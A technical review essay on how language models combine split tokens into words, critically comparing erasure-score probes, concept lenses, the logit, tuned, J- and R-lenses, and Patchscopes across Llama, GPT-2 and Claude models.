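Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of the copying heads to extract information from hidden states directly. When an attention head reads a state, it multiplies it first by a value matrix $V$ and then by an output matrix $O$. The product $OV$ determines what the head would write into the residual stream if it attended only to that state. They added up these products for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

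$$L = \sum_{(l,h)} O_{(l,h)}\, V_{(l,h)}$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ gives a vector that emphasises whatever these heads copy. This transformation is called the concept lens, and a token lens was built in the same way from the top 80 token heads.

They tested both lenses on analogies. One example starts with the vector for "Athens", subtracts "Greece" and adds "China". The answer is correct if "Beijing" has the vector nearest to the result among all the words in the task. Accuracy reached 80% with the concept lens, compared with 47% for the unchanged hidden states. The token lens worked better for changes in a word's form, such as "coding − code + dance = dancing", and also helped identify a word's first letter.

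A linear transformation can't add information to a vector, so the unchanged states already contained what the concept lens used. They scored lower because other information in the vector interfered with the comparison. One readout can therefore have low accuracy even when another linear readout can find the information. This problem affects trained probes less than a nearest-neighbour comparison, because training lets them ignore irrelevant directions.

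The word vectors came from the last token of each word, which is the right position for studying erasure, but several things weaken the evidence that surface form survives there. The paper plots accuracy for each layer but doesn't give the token lens's best layer in the text, and it doesn't separate single-token words from split ones. Many of the test words are common and probably single tokens, so they have no pieces to combine. The lens also chose only among the words in the task, whereas a probe chooses among 32,000 tokens.

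The model could also store an ending such as "-ing" as a grammatical feature, without recording the tokens that spell it. The result therefore shows that the last token's state contains some information about a word's written form, but not that `g` is still readable at `ary` after layer 9. One could check this by testing whether the token lens, applied to the last tokens of split words in later layers, identifies the preceding tokens.

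### What "erasure" can safely mean

The safest interpretation of erasure is that, at the end of a split word or name, a linear probe trained on general text has much more trouble reading the tokens. The term "erasure" is misleading if it suggests that the model can no longer produce those tokens. A high erasure score for "Calgary" is no reason to think Llama-2-7b would have trouble spelling it.

The method for listing vocabulary items doesn't depend on the token information being erased. Probe probabilities fall whether the model deletes `g`, moves it to other directions or replaces it with a representation of the city. The method only requires that these changes happen mainly at the ends of units.

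Whether the token information is erased matters for the claim that later layers work only from the whole word. Testing that claim would require an intervention. For example, researchers could split the same word into tokens in two ways that the model combines equally well, then swap the last-token states after layer 9. If later layers use only the word, the swap should not change the model's output, even when the task is to copy the original tokens exactly.

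## What else could give a sequence a high or low score?

The vocabulary lists depend on a second assumption, that the model treats sequences as units if they have high erasure scores but not if they have low ones. Other properties of the text, the model or the probes could also raise or lower the score. Each would produce a different pattern of errors, but Feucht and colleagues tested for few of these patterns.

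### Tokens that often occur together

"Gold medalists" is in the Llama-3-8b list with a score of 0.458. The model may treat the phrase as a unit, or the score may be high only because the two words often occur together. These explanations are hard to separate, because a model can learn that `pat` and `rolling` form a word only from text where they appear together, but they predict different scores for rare words and common phrases. If the score marks units, a rare word that the model knows should score high and an ordinary phrase such as "of the" should score low. If the score follows frequency, the reverse should be true.

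The closest control for co-occurrence is Kaplan and colleagues' test, which used a classifier to tell words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words from a collection of books, choosing words that Llama-2's tokenizer splits into two tokens (about 53%), three (37%) or four (the rest). They made the nonwords by shuffling the tokens but kept each token in its usual position, so the `ing` of "directing" could only be an ending. Otherwise a classifier could have identified a nonword by an ending in the wrong place.

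At each layer of Llama-2-7b, a classifier compared the hidden state at the last token of a test item with the states in a training set. It used the labels of the four most similar states to classify the item as a word or not. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

The tokens of a shuffled nonword rarely or never occur together in real text, so this result could reflect familiar combinations of tokens rather than whole words. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. Their example is "unhappiness", split into `un`, `h` and `appiness`, where that token is `h`. The pair `un` and `h` also occurs in real text, but it isn't a complete word. Accuracy reached only 61%, and they conclude that the classifier detects whole words.

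The two positions aren't perfectly matched, however, because a three-token nonword contains two unfamiliar joins between tokens by its last token but only one by its second-to-last. The classifier's mistakes could also reflect how often token sequences occur. The real words it rejected were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", and the nonwords it accepted, such as "nonwith", tended to resemble real words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's vocabulary may lack infrequent words, but a simple count of token sequences would also tend to miss rare words.

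The experiment is good evidence that Llama-2-7b recognises many split words at their last token. It doesn't validate the erasure score, because the classifier could use any difference between the hidden states of words and nonwords. The score measures only how much harder certain tokens become to read. A word and a nonword could have very different hidden states and still lose token information at the same rate. Calculating $\psi$ for the same 10,000 words and their shuffled versions would test the score directly. If the nonwords scored as high as the words, the score would not be a sign of recognition.

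The experiment also does not cover phrases such as "gold medalists". The patching control in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* used pairs of separate words, but these were ordinary pairs such as "the cat" rather than fixed or very common phrases.

### A baseline from text alone

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of how much more often words occur together than they would by chance:

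$$\text{PMI}(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \log_2 \frac{P(w_1,\dots,w_n)}{\prod_i P(w_i)}$$

If each of two words makes up one in 10,000 words of a text, they would be adjacent by chance about once in 100 million positions. If they are actually adjacent once in a million positions, their PMI is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6.

PMI can be computed from text alone, without a language model. *SupraTok* (Tănase and Pelican, 2025) uses it to find phrases that a tokenizer could keep as single tokens, starting from sequences of two to six words that have a PMI of at least 2 and occur at least 100 times. The minimum count matters because PMI overrates rare sequences. In a sample of 256,000 tokens, two tokens that each occur twice, both times together, have a PMI of about 17, whether they form a name or a repeated typing error.

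Feucht and colleagues report no comparison with PMI or any other simple baseline. One could segment the same documents with PMI instead of $\psi$, using counts from a much larger body of text, and calculate precision in the same way. If PMI found words equally well, the published precision would not show that the probes add anything. The erasure score might still be useful because, unlike PMI, it describes a particular model and not just the text. The most informative sequences would then be those that score high on one measure and low on the other.

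### Predictable text

At layer 1, a probe can guess the first token of a strongly associated pair from the second, such as "New" from "York". This raises the first token's probability, so it can drop more by layer 9. A surprising pair starts with a lower probability and can add less to the score, even if the model combines both pairs equally well.

Next-token prediction could also affect a sequence's score, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss of information about the current token. As a hidden state fills with information for predicting the next token, information about the current token may become harder to read. This is a plausible concern for CounterFact, where a template phrase such as "is in" follows the subject. But in running text, the next token is often easier to predict inside a word than at its end. After `_Cal` and `g`, `ary` is a fairly easy guess, while many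 different tokens can follow "Calgary". If next-token prediction caused the loss, the loss should be greater inside words than at their ends, yet Feucht and colleagues found the steepest falls at last tokens.

The text before a sequence affects its score more directly, by changing the gains in readability that raise many of the highest published scores. The same word could rank high after one word and low after another. A revealing context might also let the model identify a name before its last token, which would change where readability falls. Scoring one word in many sentences would show how much context matters. The published lists don't show how much the scores varied.

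### Repeated text

The rule that a segment must occur at least twice favours boilerplate, such as the Wikipedia heading "External links" and the category label "1992 births". On the Pile, the Llama-3-8b list includes a database command containing "INSERT INTO" (ten occurrences) and program code containing "internal static" (nine). A single document could supply all the occurrences of such an entry, so counting documents instead of occurrences would remove some of these entries.

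Filtering the documents would also help. Tănase and Pelican measure the variety of character pairs in each document, since low variety often indicates boilerplate. They keep 10% of the least varied documents, 50% of the middle group and 90% of the most varied.

Repetition determines which sequences can enter the list, but it doesn't explain their high scores. Feucht and colleagues used the same 500 Wikipedia articles for both models, yet headings and category labels are common near the top of the list only for Llama-3-8b. Boilerplate isn't necessarily an error, because a model trained on a vast number of pages containing "External links" may well store the phrase as a unit. Comparing the heading with the same words in an ordinary sentence would show whether the high score comes from the phrase or from its position on the page.

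### Forgetting everywhere

Long sequences can score high even if the model contains no units at all. Suppose that the probability of every token fell by the same amount $d$ between layers 1 and 9, at every position and offset. With $2n-2$ rewards and three penalties, a sequence of two or more tokens would then score

$$\psi = \frac{2n-5}{2n+1}\, d$$

The score is $-0.2d$ for two tokens, $0.33d$ for four and $0.71d$ for ten. If forgetting were completely uniform, the whole document would therefore get the highest score.

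Most of Llama-2-7b's top entries are short, so its forgetting clearly isn't uniform. But where token information fades faster than usual over a stretch of text, the formula is biased towards one long segment. This might explain some of the long entries for Llama-3-8b, such as the ten-token "game goes in extra time, if the scored". Subtracting the average fall at ordinary tokens from each $\delta$ would remove part of this bias.

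### Rare tokens

A token that starts with a low probability can add little to the erasure score. If one token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and another's falls from 0.18 to 0.02, both lose eight-ninths of their starting probability, but the first adds 0.8 to the sum in the score and the second adds only 0.16. A probe trained on few examples of a token will tend to give it a low probability even at layer 1, so words made of rare tokens should score low regardless of how the model treats them.

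Feucht and colleagues checked for frequency effects in the average accuracy curves, which doesn't show whether token frequency affects the ranking of individual words. Comparing each word's score with the number of training examples the probes had for its tokens could test this. Dividing each fall in probability by the layer-1 probability would correct for some of the difference between tokens, but the result would be unreliable when the layer-1 probability is very low.

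### The same layers for every word

The score compares layers 1 and 9 for both models and all word lengths. In Llama-2-7b, layer 9 should be late enough, since *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that even six-token words were mostly combined by layer 6.

Layer 1 may be too early a starting point for scoring longer words. Copying the last token's hidden state from one three-token split to another closed 80% of the gap by layer 3 when the splits differed only in their middle token, but took until layer 5 when they differed in the first. After layer 1, the state at `ary` may therefore contain little about `_Cal`. If it gained this information by layer 3 and lost it by layer 9, the score would show almost no change. Using the highest probability in the first few layers as the starting point would avoid this problem.

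Other models may need a different endpoint. In models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, layer 9 would often be too early for words of three or more tokens. Feucht and colleagues tried other endpoints only for Llama-2-7b.

### No list of right answers

Split words and spaCy's named entities only approximate the model's real units, so both precision and recall are ambiguous. "Gold medalists" may be an error, or it may be a real unit that is neither a split word nor a named entity. "Chromatic" may be missing because the method failed to detect it, or because Llama-2-7b doesn't combine its tokens.

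When a word is missing from the list, other evidence suggests that the erasure method usually failed to detect it. Kaplan and colleagues got Llama-2-7b to repeat 77.4% of split words, while the erasure method's recall was only 1.6%, and the rules for entering the list don't fully explain that gap. A low erasure score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a unit.

The stand-ins are also imperfect. Feucht and colleagues find words by dividing the text at whitespace, a method they call naive, and the paper doesn't mention removing punctuation. If commas stayed attached, "together," would count as a split word even though "together" is a single token, which would inflate the number of split words for both models.

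A simple program could also find split words without examining the model. Llama-2's tokens mark where a space precedes them, so the program could recover nearly every word by starting a new segment at each marked token. The erasure score is useful only if it shows which of these words the model treats as units, and a list of all the words can't be used to test that.

Researchers could train a small model on text with invented words, choosing how the tokenizer splits each word, how often it appears and what it means. They could then check whether the model had learned each word and whether that word had a high score. This would be a better reference than a dictionary, which only lets them guess what the model knows.

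### Why are the lists for the two Llama models so different?

Feucht and colleagues think that Llama-3-8b's implicit vocabulary contains mainly longer expressions and pieces of code because the model has a larger tokenizer. Entries such as "Royal Navy" and "thank you for your understanding" fit this explanation.

But many other entries start or end in the middle of a word, including "an unincorpor", "ate women's football" and "Elisio de Med". If the model's units were longer expressions, their boundaries should fall between words. The code entries have a similar problem. The one with "internal static" begins with the semicolon that ends the previous statement, so it isn't a unit in the programming language. The model could still have memorised such strings, but they aren't good evidence of a vocabulary of meaningful expressions.

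Llama-3-8b's tokenizer still splits many words, and the erasure effect appears at the ends of those words too. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their word and nonword test on Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, and found the same pattern as in Llama-2-7b. They don't say whether they chose new words for each tokenizer. If they didn't, some of the words would be single tokens in Llama-3-8b, which could make them easier to tell apart from nonwords. Even so, neither result suggests that Llama-3-8b has largely stopped combining the tokens of split words.

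The method itself probably fails for many words in Llama-3-8b. One likely reason is that the model's probes had far fewer training examples per token, so they would give low probabilities to rare pieces of words but higher ones to common words, digits and punctuation, which make up much of the list. The formula's preference for long sequences could add to this. Training the probes on several times more text would be a good test. If many more split words then appeared in the list, the old probes caused much of the problem. If the list still consisted mostly of phrases and code, Feucht and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing.

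### Invented and obscure names

Feucht and colleagues suggest that, if the score rises with how often a name appears in a model's training data, it could measure the model's familiarity with that name. They didn't test this on obscure people or invented towns.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) offers a way to sort names into known and unknown for such a test. It applies sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into separate features, to two Gemma 2 models. Some features distinguish known from unknown entities across several entity types, and the best of these are in the middle layers. Researchers could sort names with these features, train token probes on the same model, and compare the two groups' erasure scores. A clear difference would show that the score depends on the model's knowledge. If the scores were similar, the model might just erase token information for anything that looks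 like a name.

### Idioms

Feucht and colleagues use "break a leg" as an example when introducing the implicit vocabulary, but none of their four published lists of top entries contains a clear idiom. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examined how Gemma 2-2B processes idioms. One test compared "That was a piece of cake" and altered versions, such as "That was a slice of cake", with "That was easy". By layer 4, the cosine similarity to "That was easy" at the last token was about 0.6 for the idiom and below about 0.45 for the altered versions.

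Gomes then replaced individual connections between attention heads and token positions with those from the altered sentences, to find out which ones the idiomatic meaning depended on. For "a piece of cake", attention between the tokens mattered in layers 0–2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3–4. Across the idioms, most of the processing happened at the last token. The layers and position are similar to those for split words. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of meaning from that of frequency, though, because "a piece of cake" is probably much more common than "a slice of cake".

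An idiom could have a low erasure score even though the model recognises it. Gomes found that early processing made an idiom's tokens attend to each other more in later layers, and this extra attention might keep the idiom's earlier words readable at its end. In split words, by contrast, attention from the last token to the preceding one drops sharply after the first few layers.

### Other languages and code

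Feucht and colleagues chose English because they are native speakers, and hope that the method will also help with other languages. Their evaluation would need to change for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't normally put spaces between words. Researchers would need another way to decide what counts as a word before they could calculate precision or recall.

Programming languages have clearer boundaries, because their grammar defines the units exactly. The expression `x+1`, for example, consists of a variable, an operator and a number. But a language model's tokenizer doesn't follow the grammar. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) describes a tokenizer that splits the function name in `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes the tokens to `.` and `_factorial`, although the program does the same thing.

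Li and colleagues tested nine models on Java and Python programs before and after changes of this kind. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, changed its prediction 6.09% of the time on average, and up to 60% for a single type of change. They traced the problem to the early layers, where the model's tokens don't match the units of the grammar. This suggests that models don't always recover the same unit from different tokens.

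A reference list based on grammar would therefore be exact, but the erasure method couldn't always match it, because its segments consist of whole tokens. When the tokenizer joins the first letters of "factorial" to the preceding dot, as in `.factor`, any segment that contains the full name also contains the dot, even if the model represents "factorial" as a unit.

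## What does the logit lens show about multi-token words?

The erasure score can show that "Calgary" is a unit, but not that it is a city in Canada. An older technique, the logit lens, turns a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens that a person can read. It is limited for multi-token words because the list normally consists of guesses about the next token and can never include a word that the tokenizer splits.

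### Reading a hidden state early

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. A language model makes its prediction by rescaling the final hidden state and multiplying it by an output matrix, $W_U$. The lens applies the same two steps to a hidden state from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

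Nobody has to train anything, because the lens uses only the model's own weights. It can work because each layer adds to the residual stream. In a model with $L$ layers, the final hidden state is the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum of the later layers' updates to the hidden state, so it gives sensible results only if those layers refine a prediction that is already there and keep it encoded in roughly the same directions.

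In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, this held surprisingly well. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense, later layers produced words of the right general type, and the guesses often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. In one example, GPT-2 receives "autoregressive" as two tokens, `aut` and `oregressive`. At `aut`, the lens first showed "oreceptor" and, in later layers, "oregressive". Both complete a real word, so the model was probably using some knowledge of whole words, but the lens could show only the missing piece.

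### Next token or nearby tokens?

A logit lens applied at `ary` in "He left Calgary again" ranks candidates for the next token, such as `_again`. The erasure score instead uses probes trained to recover `ary`, `g` and `_Cal` from the same state. Feucht and colleagues also have a probe that predicts the next token, much like the lens, but the score doesn't use it.

The lens is more likely to reveal the name one position earlier, at `g`. A high rank for `ary` there would suggest that the model is predicting "Calgary". However, a model could predict that token because `_Cal`, `g`, `ary` is a common sequence, without representing the city.

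The two readouts also fail for different reasons. An erasure probe is fitted to its own layer, but its training data may include too few examples of a rare token. The logit lens doesn't have this shortage, but its weights suit the final layer and may not fit an earlier one.

This matters because erasure happens early. The score compares layers 1 and 9 of 32, and the logit lens tends to be least reliable in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a text on which the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which also has 32 layers.

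The outputs also differ, since the lens ranks single tokens for one position, while the erasure score is one number for a span of any length. The lens can suggest what a hidden state is about and the score can mark where a word begins, but neither can do both.

### Does the lens show erasure too?

In the 2020 post, the lens almost never showed the input token after GPT-2's first layer, which resembles erasure. nostalgebraist first concluded that the model immediately converts its input into something very different, but weakened this conclusion in an addendum because the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens, far above the bottom.

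Some tokens also kept a much higher rank than others. In a passage that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma", the word "plasma" remained prominent at its own position. When GPT-2 later had to repeat the word, the lens showed it as the next token only in the very last layers, even though the model must have kept enough information to copy it.

In BLOOM and OPT 125M, by contrast, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Whether the lens shows the current token therefore depends heavily on how a model arranges its hidden states, so a fall in the rank of `ary` under the logit lens would be weaker evidence of erasure than a fall in the accuracy of probes trained separately for each layer.

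### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for differences between layers. For each layer, they trained a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that convert a hidden state into the form the output matrix expects:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector represents the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for changes in the directions the model uses. Belrose and colleagues found that the farther apart two layers are, the more their hidden states vary along different directions, and that a few very large entries in the hidden states can distort the logit lens further.

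The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction, not the token that comes next in the text. If the model wrongly predicts "Calvary", a perfect tuned lens would predict "Calvary" too. This keeps the lens from learning facts about the text that the model never used. Erasure probes have a different aim and use the real tokens as labels.

Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens. It also removed most of the logit lens's systematic bias. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave some tokens far more probability on average than the final layer did, and the two average distributions differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers.

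In the tuned lens experiments, training a new output matrix for each layer took considerably more steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse predictions, so the tuned lens keeps the model's own output matrix. Each of Feucht and colleagues' erasure probes is a matrix of the same size as that output matrix. The tuned lens was trained on some 65 million tokens (250 updates of about 262,000 tokens each), while Feucht and colleagues reused 428,000 tokens to train their probes. The tasks aren't identical, but the comparison adds to the worry that the erasure probes had too little data.

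The tuned lens can predict better than the logit lens in the early layers without revealing more about them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens's matrix changed almost nothing in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the improvement over the logit lens came from the constant vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. Adding such a vector can improve the lens's average prediction without extracting anything more from the hidden state at `ary`.

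### One row per token

The output matrix has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. A lens gives a token a high score when the converted hidden state points in a similar direction to that token's row.

The logit lens can't rank "Northeastern" because Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits it into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`. Even if the model represented the word perfectly and were about to write it, the best direct evidence in the ranking would be `_n`, which could equally begin "nephew" or "nickel". Related single tokens might also appear as hints. Geva and colleagues used such hints to measure how much information a state contains about a subject.

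Adding up the scores of a word's pieces doesn't solve the problem, because the sum ignores their order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a sum or average of token directions is the same for "black hole" as for "hole black". Using only the first token doesn't work either, because "black hole" and "black coffee" start with the same one.

They also measured how much a word's pieces reveal about its direction. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five models, split each in two, and compared the pieces' J-lens directions (explained below) with those of all 500 intact words. The first piece was closest to the right word in 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. The average of both pieces was closest in 23% to 67%. These rates are far above chance, so the pieces carry information about the word, but a full vocabulary would include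 many more wrong words that could be closer than the right one.

A model assigns a probability to a multi-token word one token at a time, so another option is to multiply the token probabilities. But the probability of `ort` after `_n` depends on a hidden state that exists only once the model has received `_n`. The product therefore combines predictions from several positions and doesn't show what a single hidden state contains.

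As with "Harvard", whether a word has a row can depend on whether a space precedes it. Huang and Wang (2026) note in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that in the tokenizer of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, "bicycle" is one token after a space but `b` and `icycle` without one. So a lens could rank "bicycle" first at a position where the text splits the word into two tokens.

### Comparing split words with their own embeddings

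Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words, which do have a row, from Wikipedia text and split each at random into two to five tokens, such as "cats" into `ca` and `ts`. They used only words of more than three characters. They then gave the model the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the article, followed by the split word, and examined the hidden state at the split word's last token.

They also replaced the output matrix with the table of input embeddings, because the output matrix is suited to predicting the next token and they wanted to identify the word that had just ended. If the state at `ts` comes to resemble the embedding of `cats`, the layers have moved it towards the vector the model would have started from if `cats` had been a single token.

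They measured how often the original word's embedding was the closest. In Llama-2-7b, the rate started to rise after layer 4, was high from layer 8, and peaked at over 80% in layer 15. (The caption to their plot puts the peak at layers 16–17.) For 93.2% of words, the original word's embedding was the closest in at least one layer. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends.

With 32,000 candidates, a rate of 80% can't be luck. The preceding text could have helped the model guess some words, but the rates were only slightly lower when Kaplan and colleagues left it out.

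A harder test used misspelled words. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted one or inserted one, which usually caused the tokenizer to split the word. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, and for 66% of the words it was the closest in at least one layer. A perfect score was impossible because some typos fit more than one word. The result is still informative because simply joining the misspelled tokens would not produce the correct word.

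The same test can't work for "northeastern", which has no input embedding for the hidden state to resemble. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues had to use their repetition test, which relies on a method called Patchscopes. The average of the four tokens' embeddings would be a poor reference vector, since the tokens' link to the word's meaning is arbitrary. Using the hidden state at `astern` as its own reference would be circular.

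The results for split words therefore support an implicit vocabulary only by analogy. While training on intact text, the model learned a token vector for `cats` and how later layers should use it, so the state at `ts` can converge on that vector. Llama-2-7b has no token vector for "northeastern". It may still build a single representation of the word, but that representation could lie in a direction that no single token shares.

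### Why retrieval peaks later than erasure

In Llama-2-7b, probe accuracy at the last token of names and split words falls sharply by around layer 10, about five layers before retrieval with input embeddings peaks. At first sight, information about the individual tokens seems to fade before the model represents the whole word, which would be an odd way to combine the tokens.

One explanation is that the lens returns only the closest match. Before the first layer, the vector at `ts` is the embedding of `ts`, so the lens returns `ts`. "Cats" can become the closest match only after the layers have added enough of its direction or cancelled enough of the direction of `ts`. The model could have identified "cats" by layer 3 and the lens would still return `ts` for several more layers. If so, erasure of the last token would help retrieval succeed, and would naturally come before it.

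*Inside the LLM Word Factory* found in its experiments that two-token words were mostly combined by layer 2, which supports the view that combination happens early. One could test the explanation by recording, at every layer, how often the closest embedding belongs to the word's last token and how often it belongs to an unrelated word. The explanation would gain support if the closest embedding changed directly from `ts` to `cats`.

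A probe can detect `ts` as long as the hidden state retains a readable trace of that token, even when "cats" is the closest match. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that retrieval falls after layer 15 because the hidden state may be turning into a prediction of the next token, which would push the current word out of first place. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the model has split the word back into its tokens.

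The two curves also come from different words, since Kaplan and colleagues artificially split the words they used. Even if the curves had matched perfectly, they might have described different processes.

### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the tuned lens's training with a measurement of cause and effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026. Their idea was to make a tiny change to a hidden state and calculate how the final hidden states change, both at the same position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records these effects, with one entry for every pair of an intermediate number and a final number. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens:

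$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. The readout then has a familiar form:

$$\text{JLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The group usually calculated the effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

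The J-lens estimates which tokens a hidden state tends to make the model produce, either next or later in the text. At the end of "Calgary", it could rank `_Cal` highly because a text that has mentioned the city may mention it again. This wouldn't contradict the erasure probes, because it would mean that the state makes the model more likely to write the name, not that the state contains a record of the token two places back.

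The lenses gave different results on a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" but gave fragments such as "vah" in the lower 58% of the network. The tuned lens is trained to predict the answer as early as possible, so it showed "red" from 38% of the way through and mostly skipped the intermediate step.

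Across six sets of prompts, the J-lens found such unspoken intermediate words more often than either alternative. It beat the logit lens by a substantial margin on a set containing misspelled words, where the target was the correct spelling. All the targets in the six sets were single tokens.

The J-lens has only one row per token, which again limited it on longer targets. The researchers tested it on 126 prompts whose intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. It did well on single-token concepts but got sharply worse as the concepts got longer, even when they averaged the scores of all of a concept's tokens. For "photosynthesis" it found only `phot`. When the model was processing a blackmail scheme, the nearest entry was `black`.

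The J-lens is also of limited use for studying erasure, because its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. In Llama-2-7b, the first third ends at about layer 10, where the erasure comparison also ends. The proportions may differ between Llama and Claude, but if they are similar, the J-lens becomes readable just after most of the erasure happens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues left open whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether their lens fails to detect it.

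Results on small models are less favourable to the J-lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens won the remaining layer by one rank, at around 220th place. The results may disagree partly because the studies count different answers as correct. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens at most layers of Sonnet 4.5, and they see this as a strength. They worked mainly with large commercial models and don't know how the method behaves in small ones.

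### The R-lens

In August 2026, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda proposed in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* that the noise comes from the way the J-lens calculates its matrix. The calculation works backwards from the end of the network, and errors can accumulate at each layer. By the time it reaches layer 4, it has passed through nearly every layer.

The R-lens uses the same formula but changes three steps of the backward calculation. It treats the factor that rescales each hidden state as a constant, and the MLP's nonlinear activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. Where the MLP multiplies two quantities, the R-lens assigns half of the effect to each to avoid counting it twice. These changes don't affect the model's outputs. The lenses in a public collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, needed only 25 texts each.

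Blank and colleagues compared the two lenses by checking whether an expected word appeared among the top ten tokens. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures they tested. Its lead grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. They also removed the direction for an intermediate word from the hidden states on 30 factual questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction for the same word. The test is small, but it suggests that the models use the directions the R-lens finds.

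One of their examples resembles Kaplan and colleagues' typo test. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never surfaced it at that position. If this is typical, a whole word can be readable through the output matrix many layers before Kaplan and colleagues' retrieval rate peaks. The peak at layer 15 would then mark where the hidden state most resembles an input embedding, and the model could have recognised the word much earlier. A single example can't establish this, and the peak comes from a different model.

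The early readouts also contained tokens similar to the current one. For example, after "color", the R-lens showed a Chinese expression meaning "of color". A researcher using the R-lens to study detokenization would have to distinguish such tokens from evidence that the model has combined several tokens into a word. Artificially splitting words, such as "cats" into `ca` and `ts`, would make this easier because neither piece means anything like the whole word.

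Applying the R-lens and the erasure probes to the same split words in Llama-2-7b would show whether the word becomes readable before its pieces fade. The lens might not work well enough in a model of that size, since it had no advantage in the smallest models. It also couldn't output "northeastern", because it uses the same output matrix as the other lenses, which has no row for that word. Someone could add a row, but they would first have to find the right vector for it.

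### The readouts side by side

| Readout | What it estimates | What researchers must fit | Where it is most informative | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The next token | Nothing | Middle to late layers, depending on the model | Ranking of single tokens |
| Logit lens with input embeddings | The word that has just ended | Nothing | Around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-2-7b | Ranking of single tokens |
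| Tuned lens | The model's final prediction of the next token | A matrix and a vector per layer, by training | Middle to late layers; early gains may come from the constant vector | Ranking of single tokens |
| J-lens | Tokens that the state makes more likely now or later | An averaged matrix per layer, without training | After roughly the first third of the network | Ranking of single tokens |
| R-lens | The same as the J-lens | The same, with a modified backward calculation | From the first few layers, mainly in larger models | Ranking of single tokens |
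| Erasure score | How much harder the current and preceding tokens become to read | A probe for each layer and offset, by training | Between layers 1 and 9 of 32 | One number for a span of any length |

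## Can other methods read a whole phrase from one hidden state?

A lens can't output "northeastern", but Llama-2-7b can write the word one token at a time. Some methods use this ability by giving the model a single hidden state and having it write out the word or phrase. Others compute a vector for each candidate phrase and compare these vectors with the hidden state. Researchers have recovered many multi-token words and names in these ways, but they had to choose which position to read.

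### Asking the model to repeat a word

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves a hidden state from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the model on a source text and saves the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The second run uses a target prompt with a placeholder, and the researcher overwrites the state at the placeholder:

$$h_{i^*}^{(\ell^*)}(\text{target}) \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{source})\big)$$

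The function $f$ can convert vectors between two different models. If both runs use the same model, it can leave the vector unchanged. The second run has no access to the source text, so anything the model writes about that text must come from the inserted vector or be a guess.

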